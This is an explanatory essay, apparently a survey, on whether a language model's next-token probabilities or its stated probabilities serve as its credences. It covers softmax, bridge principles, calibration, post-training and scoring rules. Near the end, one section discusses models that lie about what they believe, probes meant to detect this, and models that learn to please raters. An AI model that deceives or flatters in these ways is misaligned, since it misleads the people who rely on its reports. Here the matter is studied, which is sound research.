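# Next-token probabilities and stated probabilities in language models: which, if either, is the model's prior

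## Two kinds of probability in a language model, and what a prior is for

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable each possible next word is in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to write replies one word at a time, making a new estimate after each word. A researcher with access to the probabilities can get a number for almost any yes-or-no question by checking how probable "yes" is as the next word. Anyone can also ask the model how likely something is and get an answer such as "70%". Researchers have treated both numbers as measures of how strongly a model believes something, but the two often differ.

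The disagreement matters for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. The theory starts from the agent's degrees of belief, called its prior. Without a prior, nobody can work out what a language model should choose under the theory, or tell whether a model that chose badly had odd beliefs or odd goals.

### From scores to words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, its neural network computes a logit, a score that can be any real number, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and dividing each value by their total, which makes them sum to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution.

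Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Raising e to each score gives 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The software that runs the model then has to pick one token. It could always take the most probable one (greedy decoding), but the text tends to come out generic and repetitive. Usually it draws at random, in a weighted lottery where each token's chance is its probability, then appends the winner and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting named temperature lets the user tilt this lottery. The software divides every score by the temperature T before the softmax, so that a token k with score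 x_k gets the probability

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Low temperatures pile the probability onto the leading token and high ones flatten the distribution, as the same four words show:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
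| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

A user can change a model's next-token probabilities without changing the model, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to read its beliefs off them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that a model's beliefs, if it has any, presumably lie in its trained weights, so a number that depends on a user's setting is liable to distort them. They suggest using the training temperature, typically 1, as the non-arbitrary choice, and sampling from the whole distribution instead of a shortlist of the top tokens.

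### A probability written as text

A language model states a probability the same way it produces any other text, one token at a time. Keeling and Street give the example of asking a model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The model computes a next-token distribution, and the software samples "99" from it. The model then computes a new distribution given the text that now ends in "99", and the software samples "%". The user reads "99%", but another run might have given "95%" or "90%", each with its own probability.

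The model also has a distribution over the numbers it might state. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training models to express how sure they are, computes this distribution directly. The model is prompted to complete the phrase "Confidence: " with a whole number from 0 to 100, and the method applies the softmax to the scores for those 101 tokens alone. The result gives the probability of each numeral as the next token. If a model asked about the chance of rain puts 0.9 on the token "40", it is very likely to reply "40%", but the 0.9 is not evidence for a 90% chance of rain.

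Suppose a model is asked "Will it rain tomorrow?" at temperature 1. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.56 and "no" 0.24, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other openings such as "It" or "I". Its token readout, the share of "yes" in the combined probability of "yes" and "no", is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. When asked "What is the probability of rain tomorrow?", the same model replies "40%" six times in ten, and "30%" and "50%" two times in ten each, so its stated probability is usually 40%. Both questions are about the same weather, but rain is more likely than not only according to the token readout.

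Experiments on real models use a similar method. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, put identical questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weights model, and varied only the closing instruction. The instruction was "Answer with one word: yes or no." for the token readout, and a request to give a probability for each answer in a fixed format for the stated probability. The one-word instruction worked well, with "yes" and "no" together typically taking about 97% of the next-token probability. The stated numbers were coarse, with only eight different values across 960 replies, and 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of them. Li and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that "An LLM has no single probability for an answer."

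### What a prior does

Decision theory assigns probabilities to propositions. A proposition is what a sentence claims about the world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies it with the set of possibilities in which the claim is true. "It will rain tomorrow" and "Tomorrow there will be rain" are different token strings that express the same proposition. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1.

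In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) stress the difference between having a credence of 0.5 and believing that the chance is 0.5. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of nearly 1 that its chance of heads is one half and a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. The questions "Will it rain?" and "What is the probability of rain?" differ in a similar way. This is one reason to be careful about treating the replies to them as rival measurements of a single quantity.

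A prior is the set of credences an agent holds before it gets a given piece of evidence. Suppose an agent considers whether the barometer will fall tonight and whether it will rain tomorrow. Its credences are 0.30 for a fall and then rain, 0.10 for rain without a fall, 0.15 for a fall and then a dry day, and 0.45 for a dry day without a fall. Its prior for rain is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. Then the barometer falls. The standard rule for learning, conditionalization, sets the possibilities that the evidence excludes to zero and scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to one. The agent's credence in rain becomes 0.30 / 0.45, or about 0.67, which is its posterior. An agent that began at 0.70, and likewise took a falling barometer to be three times as probable before rain as before a dry day, would end at about 0.88. The choice of prior matters because the posterior depends on it.

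Credences determine a choice only when combined with utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent prefers each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. According to expected utility theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of 5 in any weather, staying dry without it has a utility of 10, and getting wet has a utility of 0. The expected utility of taking the umbrella is therefore 5, and the expected utility of leaving it at home is 10 times the agent's credence that the day will be dry.

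With a credence in rain of 0.40, leaving the umbrella is worth 6 and the agent should leave it. With a credence of 0.70, leaving it is worth 3 and the agent should take it. The imaginary model's two numbers thus lead to opposite choices, and an observer has to settle which number counts before judging whether the model chose rationally. A tradition going back to the statistician Leonard Savage runs the calculation backwards and treats credences as whatever numbers, combined with utilities, would make sense of an agent's choices. Keeling and Street contrast it with the view that credences are real mental states that help to cause behaviour.

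### Coherence and calibration

Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability, which require that no credence is negative, that the credences in a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to one, and that the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. The last rule is called additivity. Under these rules, the credences in "rain" and "no rain" sum to one, as do those in "rain", "snow" and "neither" if the agent treats rain and snow as exclusive.

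The conjunction rule follows. Rainy days are either windy or not, and neither case can have a negative credence, so "rain and wind" can never be more probable than "rain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* gives the general form, No Drop: if one proposition entails another, the credence in the first should not exceed the credence in the second. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that is 70% sure the evidence supports a claim and, for the same case, 60% sure that it does not. These credences sum to 1.3, which breaks additivity, and anyone who bets at those prices is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

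Coherent priors can differ widely. After a hundred black ravens, some make the next raven more likely to be black and others make it less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bayesians disagree about whether rational priors must satisfy any requirement beyond coherence. So even if one of a model's two sets of numbers is coherent, that would not be enough to make it the model's prior.

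Coherent credences can also be far from the facts. A forecaster in a desert town where it rains one day in ten might give 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to a dry day every day. These probabilities sum to one, and no bookmaker can exploit them with a Dutch book, but they are poorly calibrated because they don't match how often it rains. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define a predictor as calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct.

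A system can also be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose half of all days are wet, and a system answers 0.5 every day to "Will it rain?" but answers "Will it stay dry?" with 1 on days that turn out dry and 0 on days that turn out wet. Each set of answers is perfectly calibrated, but the two answers sum to 1.5 on dry days and 0.5 on wet days, rather than 1. A system can also pass both tests and still be useless. Li and colleagues point out that giving 1/3 to each of three exclusive labels, and 2/3 to the negation of each, satisfies every identity they check but gives no information about the case at hand.

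### Base models and post-trained models

The meaning of the two probabilities depends on how far the model's training has gone. Jurafsky and Martin describe pretraining as showing the model enormous amounts of text and adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Over many examples, the model keeps this loss low by matching frequencies. If 70% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with "yes", the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70. When a base model, which has had only this training, writes "70%", it is predicting the number that a document that begins with the same text would contain.

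Developers usually train the model further, first on instructions paired with suitable responses, and then on people's preferences between alternative replies, using reinforcement learning or a similar method that raises the probability of the preferred replies. The result is a post-trained model, and the assistants on the market are of this kind. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, describe the change as a move from estimating a distribution to predicting a single best response.

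Wagner and Abend give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that guesses heads 60% of the time and tails otherwise will be right 52% of the time, while one that always guesses heads will be right 60% of the time. Rewarding correct guesses therefore pushes the model's probability of "heads" towards 1, even though the coin still lands heads 60% of the time. In practice, developers limit this shift by adding a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained distribution. Wagner and Abend conclude that the probability of a reply from a post-trained model shows what the model should output, and should not be read as its confidence that the reply is true.

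Hofweber and colleagues draw a line at the same place for a different reason. On their account, a base model's internal states are correct if they help it match the training text, whether or not that text is true. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for those states, and only then might they be beliefs. Post-training may therefore turn a model's states into beliefs while distorting the probabilities we might use to read them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and that post-training makes calibration worse even where accuracy improves. They also found no calibration results in the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families.

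It is also unclear which of the two numbers is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reach different conclusions and shows that which number looks better can depend on how one measures, even when the model's answers stay the same.

### Which number, if either, is the prior?

Hofweber and colleagues hold that the next-token probabilities contain the model's credences, which can be found by comparing the probability of assent with the probability of dissent. Others favour the stated probability, because a model that reports a number is answering a question about the world and not just choosing a word. On a view in Savage's tradition, the prior is whatever set of credences best explains the model's choices, and neither number has special standing. Sceptics reply that neither number may be a credence, since language models may have no credences, or may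 have credences that current methods cannot reliably find.

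## The view that next-token probabilities are the model's credences

Hofweber and colleagues hold that a language model's credences are already in its next-token probabilities. If they are right, we only need a rule for reading the credences off the probabilities. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, earlier defended the related idea that small language models with suitable training have coherent degrees of belief.

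One argument for the view is that the network computes the probability of "yes" before the software samples anything, so that number describes the model itself, whereas a stated probability also depends on random sampling. Next-token probabilities can also be measured for any proposition that someone can put into a question. Measuring them doesn't rely on the model's self-knowledge. A person can be very sure that Paris is in France without being good at putting a number on that confidence, and the same may be true of a model. Even an accurate stated probability could fail to give the model's credence, since a belief about a chance is not a credence.

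The argument rests on one premise, that the more confident a model is in a proposition, the higher the probability it gives to "yes" when asked about it, all else being equal. Hofweber and colleagues call this connection natural and do not derive it from anything more basic. Most of the objections concern cases where factors other than confidence also affect the probability of "yes".

### From "yes" to a credence

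Hofweber and colleagues link next-token probabilities to propositions with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They put the proposition p into the question "Is it the case that p?" and look at how the model would reply. Their starting formula is

cr(p) = P(Yes | Is it the case that p?)

where cr(p) is the model's credence in p. Keeling and Street, who examine the same idea as critics, call this the simple bridge principle.

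Suppose someone asks a model whether it will rain tomorrow. The model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "yes", 0.10 to other affirmative replies, 0.30 to negative replies, and 0.10 to all other replies. The simple principle gives a credence of 0.50, which is too low because replies such as "yeah" and "indeed" also mean that it will rain.

One repair is to force a choice, either by adding an instruction to answer yes or no or by blocking every other token. Hofweber and colleagues avoid this because it changes the text or the model, so the method would no longer apply to every model as it stands. They add up all the ways of assenting instead, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more". If AS is the set of these assent sequences, the probability of assent is

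as(p) = Σ_{s ∈ AS} P(s | Is it the case that p?)

which comes to 0.60 for rain. Keeling and Street's version, the additive bridge principle, adds up the single tokens that mean the same as "yes".

This figure is still too low. Some of the probability goes to replies that have nothing to do with rain, such as a statement that an AI model cannot discuss the subject. Keeling and Street point out that a model gives some probability even to "triangle" and "Basingstoke". Hofweber and colleagues therefore define a probability of dissent, ds(p), in the same way as as(p), and compare the two:

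cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

For rain this gives 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67. Keeling and Street call it the normalised bridge principle.

| Formula | Keeling and Street's name | Credence in rain |
|---|---|---|
| P(Yes) | Simple | 0.50 |
| as(p) | Additive | 0.60 |
| as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)) | Normalised | 0.67 |

The choice of formula can affect what the agent should do. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella and leaving it are equally good at a credence of 0.50, but taking it is clearly better at 0.67.

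The token readout approximates this formula, and Hofweber and colleagues call it the Yes-No approximation. If "no" has 0.28 of the 0.30 probability for dissent, the approximation gives 0.50 / 0.78, or 0.64. They leave it to experiments to determine how accurate the approximation is for a given model.

The full formula needs a list of assent and dissent sequences, which Hofweber and colleagues do not supply. They accept that compiling one involves debatable choices, and that what counts as assent might vary with the question. The list would also be endless, because Keeling and Street note that there are infinitely many ways to affirm something in several tokens. A researcher can avoid listing them all by sampling replies, though someone still has to decide which replies count as assent. In 1,000 replies to the rain question, about 600 would assent and 300 would dissent, and the resulting ratio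 would usually fall within about 0.03 of the true one.

### A measure over strings and a measure over propositions

Part of this construction obeys the axioms of probability automatically. The softmax makes the next-token probabilities sum to one, and the chain rule extends this to longer replies by multiplication:

P(t_1 … t_m | c) = P(t_1 | c) × P(t_2 | c, t_1) × … × P(t_m | c, t_1 … t_{m−1})

where c is the prompt and t_1 to t_m are the tokens of the reply, including the one that ends it. If "urgent" has a probability of 0.50, and "review" followed by the end of the reply has 0.90 after "urgent", then the reply "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45.

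Dixon (2026) explains in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that, for each fixed prompt, the model defines a probability measure over complete replies. The probabilities are never negative, sum to one and add up across exclusive groups of replies. If a researcher sorts the replies by meaning, the probabilities of those groups are additive too, which is why assent, dissent and everything else sum to one in the rain example. Dividing the probabilities of assent and dissent by their total makes those two sum to one, so a credence of 0.67 for rain always comes with 0.33 against it.

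Changing the prompt changes the probability measure. The probabilities of "yes" after "Is it the case that it will rain tomorrow?" and after "Is it the case that it will not rain tomorrow?" are conditional on different strings. No text begins with both questions, so they are mutually exclusive events in the space of strings, and the probability axioms don't connect probabilities that are conditional on mutually exclusive events. A model could give an assent ratio of 0.67 to each question and still be a valid probability measure over strings. As credences in propositions, however, the two numbers violate additivity, because they sum to 1.34. Nothing in the construction prevents a conjunction error either, since "Is it the case that it will rain and be windy?" is another string.

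A researcher can restore additivity by putting a complete list of exclusive answers into one question, but only within that question. If a second question splits "rain" into "rain before noon" and "rain only after noon", the model's probabilities for the two parts need not add up to the probability it gave "rain" in the first.

Hofweber and colleagues accept all of this. In their view, assenting to "not p" as strongly as one dissents from p is at most a requirement of rationality, not part of the definition of credence. We treat people the same way. Someone who thinks rain is 67% likely and a dry day is 67% likely still has credences, though irrational ones.

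For models that aim at truth, Hofweber and colleagues defend the requirement with an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. Credences are scored by their squared distance from the truth, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and a lower score is better. Whether or not it rains, credences of 0.67 in rain and 0.67 in no rain score 0.33² + 0.67², or about 0.56, while credences of 0.50 and 0.50 score 0.50. The coherent pair is therefore certain to be more accurate. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whichever propositions turn out to be true.

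A drawback of separating credence from coherence is that incoherent readings become evidence that the model is irrational and can no longer be evidence against the definition. We can't tell from the readout alone whether the model is irrational or the measurement is poor. Li and colleagues found that the token readout and the stated probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B err in opposite directions, and they conclude that part of the incoherence comes from the readout.

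### Competition among wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed the need to add up the probabilities of an answer's many wordings. It studied multiple-choice tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models that had not gone through the post-training of later chat assistants. The usual method was to pick the answer option with the highest probability as a continuation of the question. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". The model may well identify a bath as the answer, but most of the probability for that idea goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little, so "puddle" can get the highest probability of the four.

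Their second example concerns the most populous country in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "Canada" the higher probability when the researchers replace "USA" with "U.S. of A." Both names express the same answer, so the reversal comes entirely from how common each name is.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer is:". Suppose the question raises "whirlpool bath" from 0.0001 to 0.01 and "puddle" from 0.005 to 0.02. "Puddle" still has the higher probability, but its score is 4 and the score for "whirlpool bath" is 100. The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a science test. It lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test of choosing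 the right ending for a passage.

These scores help to rank answers, but they are not credences. A score of 100 is not a degree of belief, and rescaling the scores to sum to one would not turn them into degrees of belief. They measure how much the question raises an answer's probability and leave out how probable the answer was to begin with, which a prior should include. If a doctor's question fits a common disease and a rare one equally well, the common disease should usually get the higher credence, but dividing by the generic probability tends to remove that advantage.

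Summing over wordings, as the Minimal Assent Connection does, keeps the result a probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for how much probability the sum recovers. For a question x and a set of answer choices, the competition is

Σ_ℓ (P(G_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x))

where ℓ is a choice and G_ℓ is the set of all strings that mean the same as ℓ, including ℓ itself. In the rain example this is 0.10 for assent plus 0.02 for dissent, or 0.12. Competition cannot change which choice comes out on top if the probability on all other strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading choices. For a yes-or-no question, that means the leading word must hold more than half of the total probability.

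This condition preserves the ranking of the answers but does not determine the numerical credence that decision theory requires. If "yes" has probability 0.60, "no" has 0.20 and other strings have 0.20, then "yes" ranks first whether the other strings express assent or dissent. But the credence could be 0.80 if they all express assent and 0.60 if they all express dissent. The Yes-No approximation gives 0.75 in both cases.

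### Hedged answers and reworded questions

Keeling and Street reject all three bridge principles. The simple principle favours the word "yes" over its synonyms, and the probabilities of assent and dissent do not sum to one under the additive principle. The normalised principle fixes both problems by excluding replies that are neither assent nor dissent, on the grounds that they carry no information about the model's credence. Keeling and Street agree that this is true of "triangle", but not of "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" or "unsure", which express attitudes towards the proposition just as "yes" and "no" do.

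Hofweber and colleagues have a reason to leave these replies out. An agent should say "I am certain that p" only if its credence in p is very high, so whether a model's stated confidence matches its credences has to be tested. That test would be partly circular if stated confidence helped to determine the credences. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only "p" as assent.

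This explains why hedges should not define credence, but it doesn't deal with a model that mostly hedges. Suppose a model replies "I'm not sure" with a probability of 0.94, "yes" with 0.05 and "no" with 0.01. The normalised formula gives a credence of 0.05 / 0.06, or about 0.83, even though the model almost never answers yes or no.

Putting the hedges back in creates a different problem, because each hedged reply comes with two measures of confidence, the degree the word conveys and the probability the model gives the word. Keeling and Street ask how to combine a probability of 0.70 for "yes" with 0.12 for "probably", and they see no obvious way to merge the two measures. If the remaining 0.18 goes to "no", then leaving "probably" out and renormalizing gives 0.80, counting it as full assent gives 0.82, and counting it as seven-tenths of a "yes" gives 0.78. The choice makes little difference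 here, but it matters a great deal for the model that is nearly always unsure.

Paraphrase is a more serious difficulty. Keeling and Street note that models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". Hofweber and colleagues define credence with one fixed question, "Is it the case that p?". This gives a single number, but Keeling and Street think that number is arbitrary. Fixing the question also leaves some ambiguity, because p can be worded in different ways, and two sentences for the same proposition may get different numbers.

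The defence that worked for incoherence doesn't work for sensitivity to wording. An incoherent agent still has one credence in rain and one in no rain, even though they don't sum to 1, but a model whose answer varies with the wording has several numbers for the same proposition, so it is unclear what its credence is. Keeling and Street suggest in passing that a defender could average over many paraphrases, but they ask for an independent reason to think the average would track the model's credence. The defender would also have to choose which paraphrases to include and how to weight them.

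Dixon offers a method for handling both synonymous replies and paraphrased prompts. In a medical example, a model gives 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation" after one prompt, but 0.20 and 0.40 after an equivalent prompt. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for urgent replies is 0.60 both times. Dixon fixes the groups of synonyms in advance and keeps a separate group for replies that fit none of them. A calibration step, fitted on other cases, then converts the grouped probabilities into probabilities for the patient's actual condition, so the 0.60 might become 0.51.

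In experiments with two models, this method recovered the correct probabilities on new cases in simulations where Dixon could compute them exactly. Rewording the prompts changed the results little, but the order of the evidence still affected them.

Dixon's method does not show that token probabilities are credences. The calibration step is meant to estimate the probability that a reference model of the world assigns given the evidence, and Dixon says that the method gives no access to a model's "true belief". We can use the calibrated probability to judge what to expect about the patient, but the language model may not use it when choosing what to do.

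Keeling and Street's underlying objection remains, which is that token probabilities attach to pieces of text, while credences attach to propositions. Asking the model a question connects the two, but we still need a reason to think that the probability of an answer measures the model's degree of belief. Hofweber and colleagues hold that what a model assents to reveals what it believes, so the probability that it assents to a claim is a natural measure of how strongly it believes that claim. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the probabilities are linked to what the model goes on to write.

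### When the first token and the written answer disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested that link in six post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. For each multiple-choice question, they recorded the option letter with the highest probability as the first token and the option the model chose in its full written reply. A trained classifier identified the option chosen in the reply with 99% accuracy. The questions included 414 from opinion surveys, which they asked ten times each with the options in a different order, and a set from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

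The models' written answers often differed from the answers given by their opening tokens. On the opinion questions, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% in the smallest Llama 2 model to 13.3% in the largest. On MMLU, it ranged from 9.0% to 51.4%. The model with the 51.4% rate was 41.0% accurate by its written answers and 34.9% by its opening tokens.

Post-trained models often begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer. The option letters then share the remaining probability, and the largest share may not go to the option the model would choose a few words later. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, yet its first-token distribution still had a most probable option letter. Instructing the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers in most models but did not remove it.

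First-token answers were also easier to sway. When the researchers added an example of the format in which the answer was "C", the largest Llama 2 model gave "C" the highest probability of any letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when it was instructed to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers shuffled the options, written answers were more consistent than first-token answers in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a similar pattern in further tests of this kind. The two methods were about equally robust only in the one tested model where they gave the same answer.

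These models are small by current standards, and the larger ones did better. Li and colleagues' 2026 work on Qwen3.8-27B suggests that newer models are good at following instructions to answer in one word, but "yes" and "no" still had a combined probability below 0.8 in 29.8% of questions about whether one of two labels applied.

Recent evidence also points to a problem that remains even when a model follows instructions. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examines how Gemma4-31B opens its solutions to school mathematics problems. The post-trained version gives its most probable opening token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most probable about 0.0000003. When the researchers forced the model to start with each of the top twenty in turn, its solutions were correct almost equally often. The base model spreads its probability more widely, and its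 accuracy does fall as the forced openings become less probable. After post-training, then, the probability of an opening token carried almost no information about whether the solution would be right. Opening a solution is different from answering "yes", so this doesn't refute the Minimal Assent Connection, but it does show that a first-token probability close to one can reflect a habit of style.

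The full definition handles much of this better than the Yes-No approximation does. It sums the probabilities of whole replies, so a reply that opens with "Sure" and goes on to deny the proposition counts as dissent. Applying it requires generating and classifying many replies, which is less convenient than reading one number off the first token.

Models that reason at length before they answer further complicate this view. Li and colleagues turned reasoning off in order to read the probability of "yes" at the first position. With reasoning on, a model might assent in 67% of its immediate answers and 95% of the answers it gives after reasoning. Both figures are next-token probabilities in the broad sense, and the Minimal Assent Connection does not settle which is the credence. Since a reasoning model normally acts after it has reasoned, the second figure seems the better predictor of its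 choices.

### Models without beliefs and models that lie

One of the two limits Hofweber and colleagues set on their account concerns base models. The formula gives a number for any model that can continue a question, but the number is a credence only if the model has beliefs. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Representing the world isn't enough, because imagining does that too. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake, while someone who falsely believes it does. Beliefs are therefore judged by whether they are true, which is not the standard for a base model's states.

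A base model might well build an internal picture of the world in order to predict text better. Hofweber and colleagues reply that even this picture would not consist of beliefs, because a simpler but false picture that predicted the text equally well would not be a mistake by the standard of the model's task. For the same reason, they do not expect a base model to be coherent. Text from the internet contradicts itself, and a model that has learned it faithfully may give a probability above 0.5 both to a claim and to its negation. In a companion experiment, they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of contradiction, and they report that the model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was.

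On this account, a model could acquire beliefs through rewards for truthful answers, through a camera that makes its states respond to what is in front of it, or through training only on text selected for being true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the link between rewards and truth may be looser than they need, since human raters can reward only what they think is true. A critic could add that if a model learned to please its raters, its standard of correctness would be their approval, and its probability of "yes" would measure how welcome that answer was likely to be.

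The other limit concerns lying. The Minimal Assent Connection is a formula that captures what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, or belief as it shows in replies to questions. They define a lie as asserting something contrary to what one believes. If a model denied a proposition it believed, its probability of dissent would be high, so the formula would give a low credence. This error would matter for decision theory because the model might plan on the basis of the belief it was hiding.

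Detecting the lie would require identifying a model's beliefs without relying on its text. Researchers have tried probes, small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes sometimes disagree with the model's own answers and tend to be more accurate. Some researchers had taken the disagreement as a sign that models lie, and Liu and colleagues examine whether it could arise in other ways. A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers may have found information that the model holds but does not treat as a belief.

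Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods of reading beliefs from a model's internal states and found that neither generalised well, even in basic ways. They also argue that such methods are unlikely to succeed for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs. Without a working method, anyone who uses the Minimal Assent Connection has to assume that the model answers sincerely.

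## The view that the stated probability is the credence

The other main way to learn how confident a model is in a claim is to ask it for a number. Wagner and Abend make the fullest case for this in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that the probability of a word and the probability of an event are different quantities, and that training makes them differ more. They propose second-order prediction, in which the model writes out the probabilities of the events as its reply. They call this "the only theoretically sound method" in the abstract on the conference's site, but "a theoretically sound method" in another version of the paper, which also allows for a separately trained estimator.

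Wagner and Abend want good probabilities for events and don't offer a theory of credence, so the view in this section needs another premise, that a model's sincere statement of how likely something is gives its degree of belief. Hofweber and colleagues' distinction between a credence and a belief about a chance makes little difference here, since anyone who knows the chance of an event should have a matching credence. For a settled fact, such as who directed *Fight Club*, there is no chance to estimate, so "99%" makes sense only as a degree of confidence.

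### Three tasks that all yield probabilities

Wagner and Abend separate three tasks. Pretraining does distribution estimation, which means learning how often each output follows each input in the data. Response prediction means returning one output for each input and scoring it, for instance as right or wrong. Target distribution estimation means using data from one source to estimate the distribution of something else, such as using text to estimate how often events happen.

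The right probability for the next word depends on the task. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that estimates the distribution of text should give "are" roughly the share it has in the training data. If the prompt instead quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to follow, the correct reply is "are", and the model should give it a probability close to 1. Wagner and Abend criticise earlier researchers for expecting the two probabilities to match and treating the difference as a fault in the model.

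Text also differs from the world it describes. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Popular opinion is also a poor guide to the truth. In a survey of American adults that Wagner and Abend cite, about 80% held that the Earth is round, 10% held that it is flat, and 10% were unsure. A model that answered in those proportions would say the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten. Its token readout for "flat", normalised over "round" and "flat", would be 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11, which is far too high for anyone with access to the evidence.

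### Guessing a coin and reporting its odds

Their central example is the biased coin from the first section, with a chance of heads of 0.6. Suppose a model has learned this chance and says "heads" with probability q when asked to guess the next toss. Its expected accuracy is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Accuracy rises from 52% at q = 0.6 to 60% at q = 1, so training that rewards correct guesses pushes q to 1, even though the model has learned nothing new about the coin. Anyone who reads q as a credence would conclude that the model is certain of heads.

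In decision theory, saying "heads" is an act, and an agent should not choose its acts with frequencies that match its credences. An agent whose credence in rain is 0.40 each day should leave the umbrella at home every day, not on six days out of ten. Wagner and Abend note that people often add randomness to their guesses, but this makes the guesses less accurate.

Now suppose someone asks the model for the probability of heads, and it replies with a number r. The training penalises r by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The expected penalty is

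0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4r² = r² − 1.2r + 0.6 = (r − 0.6)² + 0.24

The first term is zero when r = 0.6 and positive otherwise, so reporting 0.6 gives the lowest average penalty, 0.24. Reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.40. For a coin with any chance η of heads, the same steps give an average penalty of (r − η)² + η(1 − η), which is smallest at r = η.

The result depends on the penalty. If the training used the plain distance instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.6(1 − r) + 0.4r = 0.6 − 0.2r, and the best reply would be 1. Statisticians call a penalty proper if an honest report minimises its expected value. Wagner and Abend hold that even a model trained for accuracy can report its belief faithfully, because the belief is then the accurate answer. That is true if the training judges accuracy by something like a proper penalty. Ratings from people who prefer confident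 replies would not meet this condition. Training can therefore make a model's statements agree with its beliefs, but it remains open whether the training of existing models has done so.

### When word probabilities match event probabilities

A defender of token probabilities could call the coin a special case, since not every prompt asks for a guess. Wagner and Abend answer by imagining that the text comes from a speaker with beliefs about the world and goals in speaking, and asking when the probability of the speaker's words would equal the probability of the event.

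If an outcome can be described in several ways, such as "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads", the probability a model assigns to each description partly reflects how people prefer to phrase things. Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings solves this in simple cases, but the problem remains for hedged answers such as "probably heads".

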